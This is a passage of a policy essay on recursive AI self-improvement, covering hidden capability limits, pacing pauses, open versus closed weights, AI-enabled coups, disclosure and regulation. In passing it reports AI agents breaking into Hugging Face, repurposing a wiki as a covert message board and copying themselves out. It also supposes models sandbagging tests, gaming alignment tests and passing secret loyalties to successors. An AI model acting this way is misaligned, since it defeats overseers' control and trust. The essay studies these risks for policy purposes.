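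None of this explains why the limits had to be secret. Two days later, Anthropic said in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly, with few false positives. This argument has some merit. Many automated attacks on a classifier try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that get through. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has much less evidence of which wordings worked.

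The limits may not have fooled the rivals they were meant for. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that a Chinese laboratory would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full ability. But a well-funded rival could compare Fable's answers with those of other strong models, and would have good reason to.

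The outcry began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said concentrating such abilities slows science. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted by Futurism, thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

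*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how hidden limits can slow research. Much safety research involves training models or looking inside them, which is close to frontier development. Researchers couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and some became very reluctant to use Fable at all. A safeguard that alters 0.03% of answers can therefore slow much more than 0.03% of the work, since everyone working near the boundary has to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. Users also couldn't report false positives, because they couldn't see them.

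Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company announced that Opus 4.8 would openly take over flagged requests, as it already did in the other three areas. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised system card describing the new arrangement.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier in the visible version now flags more innocent requests. One user reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and another after asking why nobody had followed up a little-known paper from 2012.

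The restriction remained. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert had expected a restriction like this eventually and objected more to the hidden manipulation. Lambert wants Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards, which would require it to verify who they are. Lambert argues that science depends on many independent people testing one another's ideas, so it can't advance "only within a monolith". This goes too far as a claim about speed, since frontier AI has advanced quickly inside a few secretive companies, but it is a good reason to expect more undetected mistakes.

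Nobody has measured how much the limits slowed anyone. We can't infer much from the 0.03%, because a rival might need only a few thousand good answers about its training software. Rivals also still had Opus 4.8 and their own models. Anthropic reported in the same system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and that it had seen no sustained doubling of its own progress from AI. If that was right in June, the limits weren't keeping rivals from a doubling.

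Anthropic's own researchers kept using the model. The limits may have slowed the companies trailing Anthropic a little, but they did not slow Anthropic, which had the best model, even though the stated concern included the overall pace of AI development.

### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, responded to the hidden limits by proposing the opposite arrangement, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI and everyone else would have access to it. Howard (2026) claimed that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the arrangement would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

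The first claim is mistaken. Others could advance the frontier by using the model to build a better one. The leader could also advance it using its staff and older models, since the proposal only stops it from using its top model.

How much the proposal would slow progress depends on the models and the rivals. In the earlier example, the leader has to use its previous model and makes one and a half months' worth of progress each month, while an equally equipped rival makes two. If the rival starts three months' worth of progress behind, it catches up in six months. By then the frontier has moved nine months' worth, compared with twelve if the leader had used its best model. Progress over that period is a quarter slower, which is useful but far from a stop.

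Once the rival overtakes the leader, it has the top-ranked model and must abstain in turn, while the old leader may use the new model to compete with it. The two could keep overtaking each other indefinitely. If no rival has enough chips to catch up, the leader stays ahead at its reduced pace, and the frontier still advances.

The proposal would also make being second more attractive, because the second company would get the best tool without paying to develop it. This might slow the frontier more than the arithmetic suggests, since fewer companies would want to pay for the next advance. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could avoid a rule about "top-ranked" models by never releasing its best one, which would give it a new reason for secrecy. A workable version would have to cover internal models, and someone would have to verify compliance.

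Howard does not want to slow self-improvement. In the same thread, Howard says that people should open it up and "democratize it as much as possible". With the proposal, Howard is challenging companies that say they want a slowdown to begin, if they mean it, with their own use of their best model. The challenge is still valid despite the mistake about definitions.

### A wait of 14 days

Anthropic has since adopted a small part of this idea. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research to make future models more capable. The pause is an experiment, and it doesn't involve giving others access to the model. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the industry, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes.

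The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

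The later milestone probably moves further because progress is faster by then. Two weeks without the newest model makes little difference when models improve slowly, but a large one when each is far better than the last. A company would therefore also find the same promise harder to keep just as it began to matter.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the dangerous level. Six waits would add up to twelve weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

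Some restrictions barely slow the loop. Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Research continues during those weeks, so the eventual training run can use better methods.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Separately, it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Only the limits on internal use can slow the loop, and only if they cover AI research and staff have no other model nearly as good.

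## How closure changes the danger

The danger of self-improvement depends on who runs it and who can respond, as well as on its pace, so a restriction can make it safer without slowing it, or slow it and still make it more dangerous. Compare two imaginary routes to superintelligence. The first takes three years inside a single company, where only the chief executive and a few colleagues can use the best model. The second takes eighteen months and runs through five companies with similar models. Outside testers examine these models, and governments can buy them. The second route leaves half as much time to solve alignment. But if the chief executive on the first route wants to seize power, or fails to notice that the model has gone wrong, nobody else has an AI good enough to do much about it. If there were fifty companies instead of five, and some were reckless, the slower route might be better.

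### How many could try

Closure reduces the number of organisations that can run the loop, and so the number that could lose control. Suppose each organisation that automates its AI research has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 14% with three organisations and 64% with twenty. In reality the risks overlap, because companies use similar methods and may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. This lowers the 64% figure, but the seventeen additional organisations may also be less careful than the first three, which would raise it.

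Even careful organisations have accidents. Soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three real-world incidents in its own hacking tests, and AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during testing (both reports are cited by Chan and colleagues). All three organisations employ people to prevent such incidents. A developer without such staff would presumably have more accidents and report fewer of them.

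Publishing weights would not add many serious entrants at once, because few organisations have the chips. The most worrying entrants would probably be governments. Dickson (2025) names North Korea, Iran and Russia, which may never train a frontier model but could commit their hackers, armed forces and computers to using an open one. A government that feared a permanent shift in global power would also have a motive to take risks.

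Dickson also expects some individuals to set agents loose on purpose, as the anonymous creator of ChaosGPT did in 2023 by telling an agent to destroy humanity. That agent achieved nothing. A more capable one still wouldn't have the chips to improve itself, though it could do harm without self-improvement.

### What nobody can take back

A company that sells access to a model can withdraw that access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The US government had also used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 temporarily. Neither step would have worked on a model with published weights, because nobody knows who has copies. Two members of Congress have since introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to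 be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz points out that open-weight models can't have such a switch, and that the bill leaves them out.

The ability to recall a model matters more when models help make other models. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it released three months ago tends to approve bad training examples when grading them. If the weights are closed, the developer can withdraw the model, look up which customers used it for grading, and warn them. If the weights are open, it can only publish a warning, and other people may already have used the faulty model to train new models and published those too.

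As Dickson (2026) warns, publishing a model also lets people remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without them. Dickson cites a 2025 study in which the best closed models outperformed virologists at solving practical problems of the kind that arise in laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Open models have usually matched such abilities within a year, and in the summer of 2026 Mowshowitz expected them to match those of Claude Mythos as quickly. Doing well on laboratory questions is only limited evidence of danger, since making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practice. But a developer that underestimates an open model can't correct the mistake after publishing it.

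Some protection may remain after a model is published. A model that never learned something can't reveal it even if someone removes its refusals, although someone could still teach the model what it lacks. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions research by the company and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising approach.

The most important safeguards for self-improvement are those that monitor agents while they do research, and anyone who runs research agents on an open model decides whether to use them.

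### Room to be careful

A company with a lead can use it to slow down for safety. In the earlier example, safety research took a little over four months longer than capability research. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival could wait for nearly all of that time and still be first, whereas a company two weeks ahead could not. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, mostly warns against concentrated power, but even it accepts that a single centralised project might race less, invest more in safety and guard its weights better.

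However, closed weights mainly give a company a lead over those who depend on open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own models and worry most about one another. A company may also decide not to give up its lead by waiting. Anthropic's 14-day wait uses little more than a tenth of a four-month lead over open models.

Some people at the companies say they would like to do more. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who would probably press a magic button to coordinate a global slowdown. He also quotes Michaël Trazzi, who says that two of the four leading AI chief executives have expressed roughly the same view in private messages. This is hearsay, but it fits the incentives. Mowshowitz compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and anyone who stays while the others chase hares goes hungry. Four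 companies might trust one another enough to slow down. That would be much harder if the weights were published, because every government with a large data centre could continue development from them and would have to join the agreement too.

### When four months become forty

The same lead that gives a company time for caution can also make it impossible for anyone else to catch up. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, roughly where open-weight models are now. At today's pace, that is a gap of four months of progress. Then suppose, for simplicity, that the leader's research becomes ten times as fast overnight, and that the follower's does the same when it reaches the same level four months later. The table shows progress in months at today's pace, counted from the level at which research speeds up.

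| Time since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 months | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 months | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 months | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The follower is never more than four months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress grows to 40 months. For comparison, 40 months before December 2026 was August 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available. A government that had only GPT-4 to defend its networks against the best AI of December 2026 would be nearly helpless. To keep the gap in progress as small as it was at the start, the follower would have to get within 12 days of the leader.

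Measures disagree on whether open models have been falling behind or catching up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and later shrank to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses other benchmarks, puts the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1. Both may be right about the models they compare, because the two dates are only a month apart and a single strong release can close a gap immediately. Neither measure puts open models years behind or shows them approaching a lag of 12 days.

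Copying is the main reason to expect the lag to shrink. Amodei says that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. Distillation requires answers from the leader's model, however. If the leader sells access to its best model, each improvement gives followers better material to copy, and the lag could shrink even as the leader speeds up. Followers can copy only the older models on sale if the leader keeps its best one to itself. Whitfill expects companies to do roughly this, using their best models internally and releasing significantly less capable ones.

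So followers have a fair chance against a company that only closes its weights, and a much worse one against a company that also stops selling access. They could still hire its staff or discover its methods themselves. RAND describes a school of thought that expects rivals to erode any early lead in these ways and is unsure only how quickly. That may well be true over decades, but during an explosion the speed matters more than the eventual result.

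Followers would also catch up if the leader reached a limit. If the leader in the table reached its limit after six months, the follower would draw level four months later. Joshua Achiam, who recently left OpenAI, has argued that intelligence will hit a physical ceiling, after which raw compute will decide who wins. Mowshowitz replies that an AI at the ceiling would use its position to stop the others from reaching it. This assumes that the AI, or whoever directs it, wants to stop them and can. But the leader could do something irreversible in those four months, and then catching up would not help the followers.

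### A few people with the best AI

Coups normally require the cooperation of many people. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that with advanced AI, a coup could need the cooperation of almost no one. They are most concerned about AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive use of superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

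Exclusive use could arise without anyone planning it. Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. These companies already use models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Today, thousands of employees at a company can use its best models because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, fewer employees will need access, and safety rules may restrict access further. The chief executive can still demand unrestricted use, for instance by arguing that it would help them get more done.

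Self-improvement also makes secret loyalties more dangerous. An executive could tell the AIs that do the company's research to build a model that appears to serve its users but secretly serves the executive. That model would then build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until a later version controlled military equipment. Today such a plan would take a lot of technical work by people, any of whom might report it, but full automation removes them. Outside auditors might find nothing, because their own AI would be much weaker than the system they were checking.

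The scenario assumes that AI surpasses top human experts in every area that matters for taking power, and that methods for detecting hidden loyalties don't improve as fast as methods for hiding them. In 2025, developers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Several companies of similar strength could check each other's systems, but a closed frontier with one clear leader removes this protection.

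Publishing weights would not fully restore it, because the company with the most chips could still run far more copies. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies share access with several independent groups, including their boards, many of their employees, auditors, and legislators from more than one party. They would let the public use AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy, but would restrict weapons research and the strongest hacking tools. Companies could do nearly all of this without publishing the weights.

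### The open letter

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, which alarmed much of Silicon Valley. The White House was debating how to respond to Chinese models whose developers had been accused of copying American ones, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the first signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, even though both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

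Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition, lower prices and customers' control of their own data. The signatories mention self-improving models only as something customers could own. They also make the safety argument that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for faults, and they give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

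Mowshowitz considers most of this a list of platitudes that commit the signers to nothing. He objects in particular to the comparison with open-source software, where many people read the code and somebody eventually spots the bug. In ordinary software, the person who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty line, and one correction can go out to everybody. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. A researcher may show that a model behaves badly without knowing which numbers to change, and a corrected version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

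Mowshowitz accepts that outside study is still valuable. He favours a suggestion from Neil Chowdhury that companies let selected researchers examine a model's internal workings without putting the weights online. The weights could still leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did soon after Meta sent download links to researchers in 2023. There is some evidence that outsiders can study closed systems well, since METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. But the company would choose the researchers. Science has often depended on people who think that everyone else is looking in the wrong place, and a graduate student with that view would probably not be chosen.

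Amodei agrees with much of the letter and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, but he disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Like Chan and colleagues, he worries that biology favours attackers, since defence against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument is stronger for computer security. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving strong hacking models first to the people who protect critical systems and sharing them more widely once those systems are secure. This delay would keep much of the benefit of openness.

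The signatories also have commercial motives. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, and customers will buy more of both if models are cheap. Mowshowitz quotes a critic who sarcastically looked forward to Microsoft publishing the source code of Windows. The charge of self-interest is fair, but it doesn't refute the letter, and it applies equally to Anthropic, which sells closed models.

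Mowshowitz's most interesting objection is that open models would leave people less free than closed ones. If dangerous models were on everyone's computers, he thinks governments would start watching what people do with them, leading to partial surveillance at best and an authoritarian state at worst. Dickson, who values open models as one of the few checks on the power of AI companies and governments, has a similar fear. Openness could therefore lead to the concentration of power that its supporters want to prevent, though it would probably take a serious attack to make such surveillance politically possible.

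Mowshowitz goes too far when he says that open frontier models cannot be made safe, since he also allows that people can disagree about how capable a model must be before it counts. Amodei's position is easier to defend. He calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous abilities, and he wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests he lists cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, but a model could pass all of them and still be a very good AI researcher. The tests would also have to measure how much a model could contribute to recursive self-improvement.

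### Theft

Model weights can leak even if a company doesn't release them. Forethought judged in 2025 that AI companies' security was too easy to get around, and considered insiders, especially senior executives, the greatest threat. A model might also copy itself to computers outside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection, partly to prevent this.

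Theft, unlike publication, spreads a model without giving the public a tool for defence or a chance to study it. Suppose the leader in the table is 40 months of progress ahead when a foreign intelligence service copies its weights. The thief still lacks the leader's chips and research methods, but it has the model immediately, while everyone else remains 40 months behind. Two actors could now misuse the model instead of one. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it may keep taking time for safety tests because it thinks it still has its lead.

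Distillation has been less one-sided, because many of the Chinese developers whom American companies accuse of it publish their weights, so researchers everywhere also benefit from the copying. A state that stole a model for military use would be unlikely to publish it. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security service, and they could also end up with a stolen model.

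The risk of theft is a strong argument for better security but a weak one for publishing frontier weights, because publication would give the weights to potential thieves and to everyone else who might misuse them.

### Overpowering others and correcting mistakes

Closure most directly affects the last two of the five premises in the argument for catastrophe: that someone or something could overpower everyone else, and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. How it affects them depends on what the company closes.

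| Arrangement | Can others match the leader? | Can anyone withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Partly, if they have enough chips | No |
| Closed weights, access on sale | Partly, until the developer cuts them off | Yes |
| Internal use only | Hardly, after a large speed-up | Yes, but perhaps only insiders |
| Internal use only, then theft | Only the thief, in part | No |

Closure strengthens the premise about overpowering others, most of all when the leader keeps its model for internal use. A lead of 40 months matters much less if everybody can rent the leader's model. The exception is in areas where attack is much easier than defence. An equally good model doesn't protect a city from an engineered virus, so wide access could help a small group do enormous damage.

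Closure can make a mistake easier or harder to reverse, depending on whether the fault lies in the model or in the people who control it. A faulty model is easier to correct under closure, provided the developer notices the fault before the model can resist. But closure makes a seizure of power harder to reverse, because the people who could switch the model off are the ones using it, and their opponents have no comparable model.

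Keeping the weights closed but selling access looks like the best of the four arrangements, because outsiders get nearly the same tool and someone can still withdraw it. The leading companies already do something close to this with most of their models. But it may not last, because as self-improvement speeds up, companies become more tempted to take chips away from customers and more afraid of releasing a dangerous model. That is also when a few months' delay leaves outsiders furthest behind.

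## Secrecy about the loop and rules for AI research inside companies

If a company keeps its weights closed but sells access, outsiders are protected only while it keeps selling. They need to know when it stops and how much of the next model the current one is building, and they can't learn either from having access to a model. Anyone can download Kimi, but its weights don't show how much of Moonshot's research is done by AI, so a company could publish its weights and still keep the loop secret. A company can also be fairly open about the loop without publishing its weights. Anthropic doesn't let outsiders download Claude, but it has published the share of its code that Claude writes and the share of its research that Claude leads.

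For now, companies mostly decide what to disclose. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration encourages to police themselves. Some of that information comes late. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks, and OpenAI seems to have known for months before anyone announced it.

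### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

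Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence included a chart showing that one new kind of training data had produced half of a recent gain, for example, a rival who saw it could skip months of failed experiments. Anyone who thinks self-improvement is dangerous should count that as a real harm, and a report on the danger should try not to add to it.

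Almost anything that would help a rival is also worth money to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether it made a particular redaction to protect its business or to avoid accelerating other developers. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

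The fear of helping rivals is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a parliamentary committee, which doesn't train models. Members might leak what they read, but letting a few of them read the evidence in confidence, which White's letter doesn't offer, would carry much less risk than publishing it.

METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy summary would be enough if every expert would draw the same conclusion from the evidence, but they might not, so other people need to see it. For example, critics of METR's estimate disagree with it about how much of the acceleration came from extra chips, and Anthropic's internal figures might help to settle that.

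Anthropic also withheld information that would have been of no technical use to a rival. Its public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version. The company judged this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that caveat would have shown the public that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded.

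The difference mattered because companies use such estimates to decide when to take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had already concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that some of the evidence for that section, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, was in a supplement that the public never saw.

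It would be better for companies to publish how fast their models are improving, how much of the research AI does, and whether they have crossed a threshold. They would show the methods behind these figures only to a body that must keep them confidential and doesn't build AI. Publishing the figures also carries a risk, since a rival who learns that a competitor has doubled its pace will try harder to find out how. Anthropic evidently finds this risk acceptable, since it let METR publish the estimate of about two.

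### What existing rules cover

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly deal with models that companies release. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, goes furthest on internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks. The public cannot read these summaries. The Act defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. A company whose research became five times as fast would not have to report the speed-up if it judged that no such incident was likely to follow.

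New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It would apply if agents escaped from a test, but the state would learn little from an incident report about how much of the company's research its agents had been doing.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the market. According to a recital, a passage that explains the law's intent, a model used only for internal processes doesn't count as being on the market if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue either way about whether research on its next model is essential to a product. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the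 market and lighter tests during development, so a model may spend months working on its successor before it is fully assessed.

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. One of the works they cite, Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026), examines American and European rules. It finds that the rules leave it unclear whether they cover internal systems, that they rely on assessments of a model at single points in time although companies keep changing it, and that regulators depend on information only the companies have.

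The newest American rules are in an accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

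The accord's effect on self-improvement will depend on whether its controls and audits cover automated research. An auditor who looked only at products on sale would miss the models a company keeps for its own researchers.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled in Congress but that this could change when Democrats take over both houses in January. Dario Amodei published his five principles with that in mind. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would require risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and capability thresholds. The first principle would require companies to assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, which would close the gap in current laws.

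### Reporting how far research is automated

Reporting does not directly slow anything, but other rules depend on it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithmic efficiency is improving, because these could show that an explosion was beginning. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Economists could use that data, instead of counts of published papers, to estimate the returns to research effort. Other reports would cover how a company decides to expand its internal use of AI, which important research decisions it lets AI make, and what has gone wrong.

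Companies could comply with such a rule and still mislead. Anthropic's figure of 26% depends on how Claude sorts 15,000 tasks and distinguishes collaborating from leading. If a high figure brought extra scrutiny, a company could have an employee approve each step and classify the work as a collaboration. A standard definition would help, as would reporting several measures that are hard to distort at the same time. If AI's reported share of the research stays at 26% while efficiency improves three times as fast, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

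The figures could also cause undue alarm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an explosion is close, argues that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but Narayanan finds that they ship products only moderately faster and that the benefit to users is unclear. A regulator who saw only the share of automated tasks might therefore intervene too early, which is a reason to collect measures of progress as well.

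Reporting is a small burden compared with the other measures, since the leading companies already track many of these numbers. The main drawback is that competitors also learn something from the reports, but a regulator can limit this by receiving the most sensitive figures in confidence.

### Auditors inside the company

Auditors can check whether the reports are true. Chan and colleagues suggest placing them permanently inside some companies, as American regulators do with inspectors in nuclear power stations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models.

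An auditor who works inside a company can notice things that a visitor would miss. Suppose the company tells its regulator that people review every change AI agents make to the training code. A visitor can read the policy and interview a few engineers. An auditor who sits with the engineers for six months will know whether they read the changes or approve them without reading.

But auditors see only what the company allows. The company can withhold a project from them, choose auditors who are unlikely to challenge it, or remove their evidence before publication. METR's assessment was unusually thorough, but Anthropic still controlled what the public could read. Auditors would be more independent if the law guaranteed their access and a regulator appointed them. Few people also understand frontier training well enough to do this work, and each additional auditor could leak the company's methods.

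A deeper problem is that nobody knows exactly what to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled method measures whether a model might try to undermine its developers. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

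This is a strong objection to relying on a certificate of safety, but it applies less to the loop. Auditors could begin with facts such as the share of the training code that agents wrote or the date a model began to do research, which are much easier to check than whether the model is trustworthy.

### Checks and speed limits

The remaining measures restrict what companies do with what they learn. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring an independent evaluation before internal deployment. By June, Amodei was asking for mandatory tests of risks including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his November principles, the government or licensed testers could also block internal training.

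Such a check could catch a dangerous model before it worked on its successor, and would directly slow research only modestly. In the earlier example, a company limited to the previous model loses a quarter of its pace. If it produces a new model every twelve weeks and each check takes four, its research becomes about 8% slower overall. If new models arrive every six weeks, it becomes 17% slower. Checks therefore slow research more as self-improvement speeds up, and companies would be more tempted to shorten them.

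A company could get around the rule by never declaring a model finished. Developers save many versions during training, and staff could use an early one for research while the official version waited for its test. They could also keep training a model after it passed. The rule would have to apply from the first time any version helped with research, and require a new test after substantial changes.

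With a waiting period, nobody has to decide whether a model has passed. Amodei's proposed period of 60 to 90 days would apply to any significantly more capable model, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Häggström quotes Amodei's reason for the waiting period: AI's part in research runs from routine help to full autonomy, and the law needs a line somewhere in between. Narayanan also thinks the closed loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used in a training run. He argues that people can keep control of even very capable systems as long as they take part at enough points in the loop.

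"Significantly more capable" needs a careful definition. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least five points higher than the previous one on a capability index. A company could release three models in a row to its own staff, each four points better than the last, and gain twelve points without waiting. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one for which the company had to wait. The second model would then be eight points ahead, and the company would have to wait before releasing it.

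Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. This would restrain progress from any source, including extra chips and talented people, while a waiting period affects only AI's part in the research. But its effectiveness would depend heavily on how capabilities are measured. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests, or hold back its better methods until the next period began. The limit would also treat an improvement in medicine the same as one in hacking or AI research.

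Amodei's fifth principle ties the limit to safety instead. A company whose model reached a certain level of capability couldn't continue training or deploying it without matching improvements in safety and security. This would let useful progress continue where safeguards were good and reward safety research. But somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards matched the model's capability, and Cotra's objection applies fully to that decision.

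### Data centres

Self-improvement needs a lot of chips, which are easier to find than software. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres used for automated AI research, along with plans for pausing particular computing jobs in an emergency. With the operators' help, a regulator could notice a secret training run or stop agents that had escaped their developer's control.

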